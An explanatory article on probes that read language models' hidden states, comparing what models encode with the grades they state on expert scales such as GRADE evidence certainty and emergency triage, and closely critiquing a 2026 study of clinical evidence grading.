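# What language models encode and what they report on expert grading scales

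## What does it mean for a model to encode a judgment and to report it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. People increasingly use these models to grade things on professional scales, such as the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim or the urgency of a case in an emergency department. The grade the model writes is its *stated grade*. The network computes many intermediate numbers before it writes that grade, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the experts' grade from those numbers. The probe's predictions often agree with the experts' grades better than the stated grades do. The *reporting gap* is the difference between those two levels of agreement on the same cases.

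The gap between the probe reading and the model's stated grade may have several causes. The answer format may lose information, or training may have pushed the model towards certain kinds of answer. The comparison may also be unfair, because the probe was fitted to labelled examples and the stated grade was not. There is also the practical question of whether a probe reading could replace the stated grade, for instance to pick out weakly supported medical claims for a person to check.

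### Three places to read a judgment

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's list in turn, drawing on the tokens before it as well. The list a token has after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. Researchers also call hidden states activations. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A twenty-token sentence produces 640 hidden states in that model, so researchers looking for a judgment have to choose which ones to examine. Most use the last token, because only that one can draw on the whole sentence. The right layer is less obvious. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input deal with low-level features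 of the text and that the last layer mostly helps predict the next token, so they tried five layers from the middle of the stack to the end.

After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities. The program uses a decoding rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

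A judgment can show up in the hidden state, in the output probabilities or in the written answer, and information can be lost at each step. Suppose a model has to choose among four grades and gives "moderate" a probability of 0.6 for two different claims. Most of the remaining probability goes to "high" for one claim and to "low" for the other. If the decoding rule takes the most probable token, the model writes "moderate" both times, and the written answers lose the difference between the claims that was present in the output probabilities.

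### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a scale with four grades, the probe has one set of weights per grade and gives four probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers run labelled cases through the language model, store the hidden states and fit the probe's weights to the labels, leaving the language model unchanged.

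A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred training cases perfectly even when the labels are random, so its score on those cases doesn't show whether the model encodes the labels. Researchers therefore split the data. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) fitted probes for medical evidence grades on one part, chose the best layer for each model on a second, and scored the probes on a third.

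Holding out a whole topic makes the test harder. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on true and false statements about five subjects, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test subject. Even then, success shows only that the classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

### What an expert grade is

An expert grading scale is an ordered set of levels with professional criteria. The standard one for medical evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 120 organisations endorse or use, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The review *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints the working group's definitions.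 "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means it may be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is.

Reviewers mostly reach a level by subtraction. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, as Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2*. Reviewers then look for five kinds of weakness:

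- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ between studies without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that do not match the question.
- **Imprecision:** too few participants or events, and so a wide range of plausible effects.
- **Publication bias:** a tendency for studies with positive results to reach print more often than the rest.

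Cochrane (2021), an organisation that produces systematic reviews, teaches reviewers to lower a rating by one level for a serious concern and by two for a very serious one. The lowest possible rating is "very low". Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

An example from the Cochrane handbook shows how much a grade depends on facts outside the claim. In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) present a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless deep vein thrombosis is graded "high". For superficial vein thrombosis the grade is "moderate", because the plausible range for the relative risk, 0.18 to 1.13, includes no effect. For swelling it is "low", because nobody had validated the measure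 and the people taking it were not blind to who wore stockings.

The sentence "compression stockings reduce swelling on long flights" contains none of the facts that led the reviewers to grade it "low". A model that receives only the sentence must rely on what it learned in training or on the wording.

A grade also depends partly on choices the reviewers make. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where trials suggest 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 6 to 52 fewer. If the reviewers decide that 10 fewer deaths is the smallest difference that matters to patients, the range crosses that threshold and they lower the grade for imprecision. If they set the threshold at 5, they don't lower the grade for imprecision, even though the trials are the same.

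Other professions use similar scales. Emergency nurses in many hospitals triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5. Human raters often score the quality of summaries or essays from 1 to 5. The levels on all these scales have a clear order but are not necessarily evenly spaced. For example, the step from "very low" to "low" may not be as large as the step from "moderate" to "high".

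### Order and calibration

Agreement with experts can mean at least two things. *Discrimination* is how well scores put cases in the right order. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is whether probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should turn out true.

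In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins of equal size and averaging the distance between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE). If a bin has predictions around 90% but only 70% of its statements are true, its distance is 0.2.

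A forecaster can have either property without the other. Halving all of a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities ruins their calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the cases stays the same. Conversely, if 30% of the claims in a collection are true, a forecaster who gives every claim 30% has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared distance between probability and outcome, which mixes the two properties. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% on every yes-no question gives a score of 0.25.

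With more than two grades, researchers often use a rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces each score by its position in the order and correlates the positions with those of the experts' grades. It gives 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. To get one number per claim out of a probe that gives four probabilities, Tayebi Arasteh computed an expected ordinal score:

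$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\, p_k$$

The rank $r_k$ is the number of the grade and $p_k$ is the probability that the probe gives it. Take "very low" as 1 and "high" as 4, and consider four invented claims, one at each level:

| Claim | Experts' grade | Stated grade | p(very low) | p(low) | p(moderate) | p(high) | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high (4) | moderate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.20 |
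| B | moderate (3) | moderate | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.75 |
| C | low (2) | moderate | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| D | very low (1) | moderate | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.95 |

The score for claim A is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.45 = 3.20. The four scores rank the claims in the same order as the experts do, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The stated grades are all the same, so their rank correlation is undefined. If A and B count as well supported and C and D as weakly supported, the probe has an AUROC of 1 and the stated grades have an AUROC of 0.5.

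The probe is still far from perfect. It wrongly rates "low" as the most probable grade for claim D, and its scores fall between 1.95 and 3.20, while the experts' grades run from 1 to 4. A rank measure doesn't penalize either fault. Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can reward answers that don't distinguish between claims. Always answering "moderate" is right for one claim in four here, but it would be right for 80% of the claims in a collection where 80% were moderate, and a reader still couldn't use it to decide which claims to doubt.

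### From truth to hidden knowledge

Researchers first became interested in the gap by studying a simpler property than an expert grade, whether a statement is true. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer to a question, then asked the same model whether the answer was true and recorded the probability of "True". This output probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Calibration depended heavily on format. It was good on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, but got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

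Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, went to the hidden states instead, and did so without labels. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behave like those of a statement and its negation. The probe minimises

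$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 62.8% for the models' own most probable answers. But the models were biased towards one of the two answers. Moving the decision threshold so that half the answers came out each way raised the models' accuracy to 67.2%, which closed more than half of the gap without using the hidden states.

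Burns and colleagues found better evidence of a real separation between what a model encodes and what it reports by using misleading prompts. A prefix of wrongly answered questions had little effect on most of their models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Azaria and Mitchell reported a much wider gap. On OPT-6.7B, their classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled data, averaged 71% accuracy on held-out topics at its best layer. When the model was shown a few solved examples and asked for a verdict, it got 54%. A classifier on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, also got 54%, which suggests that the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. However, OPT-6.7B was not trained to follow instructions, so some of the 17-point gap may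 reflect difficulty understanding the question rather than a lack of knowledge.

Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that this kind of classifier fails on sentences with the word "not", so it may have picked up something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded in *The Geometry of Truth* by testing probes on deliberately simple statements, including negated ones. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the difference to the hidden states of a false statement pushed the model towards labelling it true, which is evidence that the model uses this direction. However, their statements were so uncontroversial that the experiment cannot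 show whether the direction represents what is true or what is commonly believed, and scales of evidence strength exist because the two can differ.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of how such a direction could form. It shows that in a one-layer toy model, the direction can arise when true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near false ones, because separating the two then helps the model predict the text that follows. This account is about truth, and extending it to evidence grades would require further argument.

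There is still doubt about how general the direction is. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) probed models' own answers on a range of tasks, which are messier than statements about cities. Their probes worked best on the exact tokens that hold the answer but transferred poorly between datasets, and most of the transfer disappeared once they subtracted what could already be read from the output logits. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped most where the model showed no preference for the right answer, including on questions where it nearly always gave one particular wrong answer.

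### A formal definition

None of this work had defined what it would take to show that a model has more knowledge inside than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, supplied a definition. Take a question $q$, all plausible answers to it, and any scoring method $S$ that uses the model to give each answer a number. Form every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to $S$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

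$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$K$ is close to an AUROC within a single question. An *external* method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an *internal* one may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

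One real example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. There are two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them puts the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when the model checks each answer does so in five pairs, and a linear probe does so in all eight.

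Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. To keep the probe from learning the facts themselves, they excluded every subject and object in the test questions from its training data. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40%. This is a relative gain, so an internal $K$ of 0.70 against an external 0.50 would count as 40%. The average gain was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A smaller run on the larger Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

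The definition requires a comparison with every possible external method, but the study tried only three. The measured gap would shrink with a better external method and grow with a better probe. The external methods also use the model's output probabilities rather than its written answers. The researchers asked the models to write scores, on scales such as 1 to 10, but dropped them because they performed poorly. The 40% gap therefore measures what is lost between the hidden states and the output probabilities. A study that compares a probe with a written grade also counts whatever is lost when the model turns probabilities into a word, and may find a larger gap for that reason alone.

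## Do models encode the strength of medical evidence, and can they state it?

In June 2026 Tayebi Arasteh tested whether a probe could recover a clinical claim's evidence grade from the hidden states of 22 language models, and whether the models would give the same grade when asked. The probes put the claims in roughly the right order, but the grades the models stated had almost no relation to the reference grades. Tayebi Arasteh concluded that clinical language models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. The results do show that the probes ordered the claims better than the stated grades did, but the accuracy figures behind the paper's headline gap are unreliable. Software, rather than experts, also produced most of the reference grades.

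### Where the grades came from

Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 claims from six public sources. Two of the sources have no evidence grades: Evidence Inference, which supplied 19,670 statements about the results of single trials, and EBM-NLP, which supplied 4,853 claims assembled from annotated trial abstracts. The other four supplied the 20,611 graded claims:

- **Trialstreamer** (19,870 claims): an automatically updated database of randomised trials. Each claim is a snippet that states a trial's main finding.
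- **Medical reversals** (395): established practices that a later randomised trial found to be no better than an older or lesser standard of care.
- **Community Preventive Services Task Force** (224): findings by a US panel on public health programmes, such as asthma training in schools.
- **U.S. Preventive Services Task Force** (122): recommendations by another US panel on screening and other preventive care.

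These sources do not share a scale, so Tayebi Arasteh mapped their grades onto four levels with the same names as GRADE's. The reversals have no grading system, so each received the grade that the practice supposedly had before the trial overturned it.

| Common grade | Preventive services | Community programmes | Trialstreamer score | Reversals | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | strong evidence | none | all 395 | 513 |
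| Moderate | B | sufficient evidence | top quarter | none | 5,073 |
| Low | C | insufficient evidence | middle half | none | 10,002 |
| Very low | D or I | none | bottom quarter | none | 5,023 |

Trialstreamer supplied about 96% of the graded claims, so the results depend mainly on what its score measures. In *Trialstreamer*, Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) describe the score as an estimate of the probability that a trial is at low risk of bias. A logistic regression, trained on trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed, computes it from the words, word pairs and word triples in a trial's title and abstract. The score ranks trials fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. As a yes-or-no classifier, however, it found only 46% of the low-risk trials, and only 44% of the trials it classified as low-risk were low-risk. Marshall and colleagues wanted the score to move better trials up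 a list of search results, which requires only a rough ranking.

Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials by this score and cut the list into bands, because a fixed threshold would have put almost every trial into one grade. A claim's grade therefore depends on how its trial ranks against the other 19,870, which no model could know from reading the claim. For example, the claim "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" (lightly edited by Tayebi Arasteh) is graded "very low", but it doesn't mention how the researchers allocated treatments or who knew about the allocation. Risk of bias is also only one of the five weaknesses that GRADE reviewers look for across all the studies on a question. A large, well-run trial in this corpus cannot be graded above "moderate".

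The "high" grades have a different problem. More than three quarters of them belong to the reversals, which were graded "high" by default. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, compiled the list of reversals from 3,017 articles on randomised trials. They counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that people used it outside trials, and they note that medicine adopts many practices on nonrandomised data or biological plausibility. One entry is compression stockings after a stroke, which national guidelines recommended although few trials had studied them in stroke patients, so a GRADE reviewer would be unlikely to have rated the evidence "high".

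The wording of the reversals adds to the confusion because it describes the trial that overturned the practice. A claim about lockable boxes for pesticides in rural Sri Lanka gives the rates of self-poisoning, 293 per 100,000 with the boxes and 318 without, and ends by calling the result a reversal. A model could reasonably rate the evidence for the boxes as weak, but the scoring would count that answer as an error. A probe, however, could identify the claim by the word "reversal" or by its length, since the reversals have a median of 130 words and the Trialstreamer claims have a median of 22.

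Recommendations from the two panels are a small part of the corpus, but their grades don't fit the common scale well either. Each letter grade from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force combines the panel's certainty with the size of the net benefit. A D means the panel has moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, yet it becomes "very low" on the common scale. The panel also rates certainty separately as high, moderate or low, which would have been closer to what the models had to grade. "Insufficient evidence" becomes "low" if it comes from the community panel but "very low" if it comes from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force.

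Expert labels would have been noisy too. In *ROBoto2* (2025), a dataset of risk-of-bias judgments on trials in child health, annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models do moderately well at the same task. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgments matched those in Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time for one version of the question and 70% for another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found agreement above chance but below the roughly 80% that the most consistent human reviewers reach. The models in these studies were judging trials, whereas the models in Tayebi Arasteh's study were given only a claim.

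### Probe readings against stated grades

The 22 open-weight models have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve are general-purpose models from the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Six have extra medical training, and four have extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Tayebi Arasteh fed each claim to each model without a question and recorded the hidden state at the claim's last token. He trained the probe on 14,425 graded claims and tested it on a separate set of 3,093.

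Tayebi Arasteh got the stated grades by asking the models to rate the strength of the evidence using exactly one of the four levels. One prompt gave only this instruction (zero-shot), and the other added eight solved examples, two per grade (few-shot). A model's results counted only if at least half of its answers contained a grade and no single grade made up more than 80% of them. Six models failed this test without examples and seven with them.

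Tayebi Arasteh reports AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The median across the 22 probes was 71.8, with a range from 69.5 to 75.7. Each figure averages four tests, each setting one grade against the other three. The grades count equally, even though only 77 of the test claims are "high". No Trialstreamer claim is "high", so finding those 77 mostly requires recognising the source. A probe that found them perfectly would need to average only 62.4 on the other three grades to reach 71.8. That is close to the median of 59.9 that Tayebi Arasteh obtained for probes fitted and tested within a single source.

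The comparison with the stated grades used accuracy and rank correlation. The medians below cover the models with usable answers. The last column shows the score for always answering "low", regardless of the claim.

| Measure | Probe | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples | Always "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four grades | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% | 48.5% |
| Rank correlation with the reference grade | 0.342 | −0.034 | 0.075 | undefined |

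On average, the probes were 25.4 percentage points more accurate than the grades the models stated without examples, and 27.4 points more accurate than those stated with examples. Tayebi Arasteh compared both methods with 25%, the accuracy expected from picking one of four grades at random. But always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims are "low". That is more accurate than the median probe, and only three of the 22 probes clearly did better. Tayebi Arasteh also counted the claims that only one method got right. The median was 1,126 for the probe and 354 for the stated grade, but always answering "low" would also have beaten the stated grade on this count.

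The accuracy of the stated grades is just as hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on which grade a model gives by default. Always answering "moderate" would score 24.6%, "very low" 24.4% and "high" 2.5%. The results for individual grades suggest that the models did default to particular answers. Without examples, the stated grades were more accurate than the probe by a median of 14.0 points on the "moderate" claims and less accurate by 50.6 points on the "high" ones. With eight examples, they were less accurate by 25.0 points on the "moderate" claims and more accurate by 19.7 on the "high" ones. The examples seem to have changed the models' default answer without making the answers much more informative.

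The exclusions don't necessarily make the measured gap in accuracy conservative. Tayebi Arasteh argues that they do, because the excluded models could not give a usable grade. But a model that answered "low" every time would fail the 80% rule, even though it would have been more accurate than most of the probes.

Giving most claims the same grade doesn't raise rank correlation, even if that grade is often right. By this measure, even the weakest probe, with a correlation of 0.274 with the reference grades, did better than the best set of stated grades from any model under either prompt, which had 0.177. The 77 "high" claims can't explain the probes' correlations, because a score that ranked them all first and ordered the rest at random would have a rank correlation of only about 0.08. Most of the probes' correlation must come from how they order the Trialstreamer claims.

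The probes did worse on larger models. Within the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 75.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 at 14 billion, then rose to 72.5 at 32 billion. AUROC was 2.2 points lower for reasoning models than for the others, and medical training made no reliable difference. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models represent text in a way that stays closer to its wording, so a linear probe can pick up word statistics directly.

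Overfitting could also explain the decline. A hidden state has 1,024 numbers in the smallest Qwen3 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, but every probe had the same number of training claims and the same penalty on large weights. A probe with five times as many weights can fit much more of the noise in its training data. The decline may therefore reflect how Tayebi Arasteh fitted the probes rather than what larger models encode.

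### How much is already in the words?

A probe could predict the grades simply because hidden states preserve the words of the claim. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh built a text baseline, a classifier that uses no language model. It counts the words and short strings of letters in each claim, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), and feeds the result to a logistic regression. It reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the 22 probes.

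This result is unsurprising given how the labels were made. Trialstreamer's score is a weighted count of the words in a title and abstract, and the claim is a snippet from the same abstract, so another word-count classifier is well suited to predicting that score. The language models may have represented the claims more richly, but a richer representation helps little in predicting a weighted word count.

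Wording can also reveal a grade that experts did assign. The review *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out GRADE's conventions, under which reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. A classifier that learned those three phrases could grade such sentences well without any medical knowledge. A corpus with genuine GRADE ratings would therefore need a text baseline as much as this one did.

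Tayebi Arasteh also trained classifiers on the text and hidden states together to test whether the hidden states added anything. The text alone gave an AUROC of 78.9. The 22 combined classifiers scored 5.6 points lower on average, and none improved on the text alone. They could have matched its score by ignoring the hidden states, so the drop suggests that they fitted noise in them. Hidden states did not improve these classifiers, but they might improve a better-regularised one.

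Another test used up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades. The text baseline ordered pairs correctly more often than the probes did, by 8.4 to 8.9 points, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. The corpus contained almost no pairs with nearly identical wording but different grades. Those pairs would have been the most informative, because a baseline that counts words would score near chance on them. Without them, the test could not isolate knowledge that goes beyond wording.

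Tayebi Arasteh also removed the part of the probes' ranking that the text baseline explained. The remaining rank correlation with the grades was 0.114. The paper says this correlation was not significant in any of the 22 models. That is hard to reconcile with the 3,093 test claims, because a correlation of that size would normally be about six standard errors from zero. There may be a small signal beyond the word counts.

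Cruder features of the text explain much less of the probes' performance. The probes' AUROC was 11.3 points higher than that of a classifier using only a claim's length, its share of hedging words and how common its words are. So the probes learned more than which grades long or cautious sentences tend to have, but most of what they learned was available from the vocabulary.

### Does the signal carry over to other claims?

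A general representation of evidence strength should work under more than one grading system. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three systems and tested them on the third, excluding the reversals. The median AUROC fell from 71.8 to 52.0, no better than chance.

This is good evidence that the probes learned something specific to their sources. It is weaker evidence on whether the models have a general representation, because the test gave the probes little chance to find one. When Trialstreamer was the unseen system, the other two supplied only 346 training claims. When one of the panels was the unseen system, nearly all the training claims came from Trialstreamer, where no claim is "high" and the grade is a rank on predicted risk of bias. The grades the systems share also mean different things in each. A probe that had learned to recognise certainty would still score badly on a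 D recommendation, which is labelled "very low" even though the panel's certainty is moderate or high.

Holding out whole clinical topics gave a median AUROC of 58.0, but scores varied widely between topics, with 38.7 for excessive alcohol use and 100.0 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh traced the highest scores to topics whose claims came from a single source with its own pattern of grades, so recognising the source was enough to predict the grade. Trying to remove the source-identifying directions from the hidden states did not give a stable result.

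### Is the grade different from truth?

Strong evidence sometimes supports a claim that turns out to be false, so a probe for evidence strength should not just detect truth. In the graded corpus, the hidden-state direction that best tracked the grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 84.2. But grade and truth are correlated in this corpus because of how its sources label claims. To remove this correlation, Tayebi Arasteh built a second set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. It had 4,000 "low" claims and 234 "high" ones, and left out the other two grades because they had too few claims with a truth label.

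In the balanced set, the grade direction predicted truth about as well as chance (AUROC 50.4), and the directions for grade and truth were at right angles. Tayebi Arasteh took this as evidence that the models represent the two properties separately.

A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to recognise the style of Evidence Inference. Nearly all the "low" claims in the balanced set came from that source, which has no grades. Tayebi Arasteh graded these claims "low" because each rested on one significant trial result. The "high" claims came from the reversals and the two panels. The probe told the two grades apart almost perfectly, probably by recognising Evidence Inference's style. Its AUROC was 99.9, far above anything it achieved on the original corpus. There is no reason that style should predict truth, since half of the Evidence Inference claims are true and half are false.

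The right angle adds little evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the original corpus the angle was 89.3 degrees, even though the grade direction predicted truth well there.

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether probes could separate true from false claims of the same grade, but excluded the "high" claims because the true ones came from the panels and nearly all the false ones were reversals. That left only the "low" claims, on which the probes reached a median AUROC of 58.5 with just 34 test claims. Medical reversals show that grade and truth are different properties, but this experiment is weak evidence that the models encode them separately.

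### Steering and flagging

Marks and Tegmark steered models by adding a truth direction to their hidden states. Tayebi Arasteh tried the same with the grade direction in six models, and used the probabilities of words that express certainty to measure how certain the models sounded.

The grade direction had no more effect overall than a random one, with a larger effect in three models and a smaller effect in the other three. This does not support the idea that the models use the direction when they express confidence. However, the experiment tested only six models and measured general certainty rather than the evidence grade, so a specific effect on grading could have gone unnoticed.

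Tayebi Arasteh also proposed using the probes to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. Claims graded "low" or "very low" counted as weakly supported. The flags had a median AUROC of 69.2 and a median accuracy of 70.6%.

Base rates undermine this accuracy figure too. Of the 3,093 claims in the test set, 2,255 are weak, so calling every claim weak would be right 72.9% of the time. The flags' probabilities had Brier scores between 0.2 and 0.3, where lower is better. That is worse than the 0.198 from giving every claim the same 72.9% chance of being weak.

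A flag that ranks claims can still help a clinician who has time to check only some of them. But as Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges, a simple text classifier does about as well without access to a model's hidden states.

### What remains of the gap

The stated grades had almost no relation to the reference grades, but Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found some agreement between models' ratings and expert ratings of whole bodies of evidence. They gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, recommendations from the American Heart Association and asked them to rate the evidence from 1 to 5. The association divides its evidence into three main levels. The models' average ratings fell only slightly from one level to the next, from about 4.1 to 4.2 for the top level to 3.9 for the middle one and 3.6 to 3.8 for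 the lowest.

The same models did less well on questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. Without seeing the review, GPT-5 chose the right level of evidence quality from five options 38.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. These figures depend on how common each level was, and GPT-4o had extracted the reference labels from the abstracts. Wang and Chen did not fit probes, so their results cannot show whether probes on hidden states would have done better. The results suggest that part of the failure in Tayebi Arasteh's experiment came from the task. The heart association's levels describe evidence that a model may have seen in training, whereas nobody writes about quartiles of Trialstreamer's scores.

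Commercial tools avoid the problem by looking up the evidence. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for clinicians, launched EvidenceGrade in July 2026 to cover the many clinical questions that have no formal review (HIT Consultant, 2026). The company told Fierce Healthcare that the feature retrieves papers on a question and scores them for quality, certainty and relevance. Its grade can therefore depend on the study designs and on whether the results agree, which a one-sentence claim doesn't include.

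The difference in rank correlation holds despite these objections. In every model with usable answers, a probe could recover from a claim's hidden state part of an ordering that the model's own grades did not show. Much of that ordering can also be recovered from the claim's words, and it mostly tracks a program's estimate of the risk of bias in one trial. The probe could also learn what the labels meant from thousands of labelled claims, while the models had at most eight.

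It is still unknown whether a model encodes evidence strength as GRADE reviewers use the term. Tayebi Arasteh suggests testing this with paraphrased or closely matched claims, so that wording no longer predicts the grade. The grades would also have to come from reviewers who had examined all the evidence on each claim.

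## Do models recognise patient risk and medical errors that their answers miss?

A one-sentence clinical claim leaves out most of what determines its evidence grade. Patient messages and hospital records are a fairer test of a language model because they usually contain the facts needed to judge risk. Researchers have reported large gaps between probes and answers on this material too. The widest gap was in a study of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but much of it resulted from how the researchers scored the answers and chose the cases.

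### A 53-point gap in triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether models could pick out patients who need action from among routine messages. They used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 short vignettes, 132 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction, an obstetric emergency or a risk of suicide. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

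The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Basu and colleagues told it that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message, and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend an action. They let it answer in free text because the answer format can change how well a model appears to triage. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. It raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases, for a specificity of 84.4%.

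For the probe, Basu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the input tokens at each of the model's 28 layers and fitted a logistic regression to predict the physicians' labels. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the cases, tests on the rest and repeats until every case has been tested. Layer 23 did best, with an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted the sensitivity of 0.451 from this to get what they call a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

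The probe's AUROC of 0.982 can't be compared directly with the 45% sensitivity of Qwen's answers, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. A probe with that AUROC could also have a sensitivity of 45% if its threshold were high enough. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Qwen's answers have an AUROC of about 0.65, which is 0.33 below the probe's. In accuracy, the gap is 26 points, with 96% for the probe and 70% for the answers.

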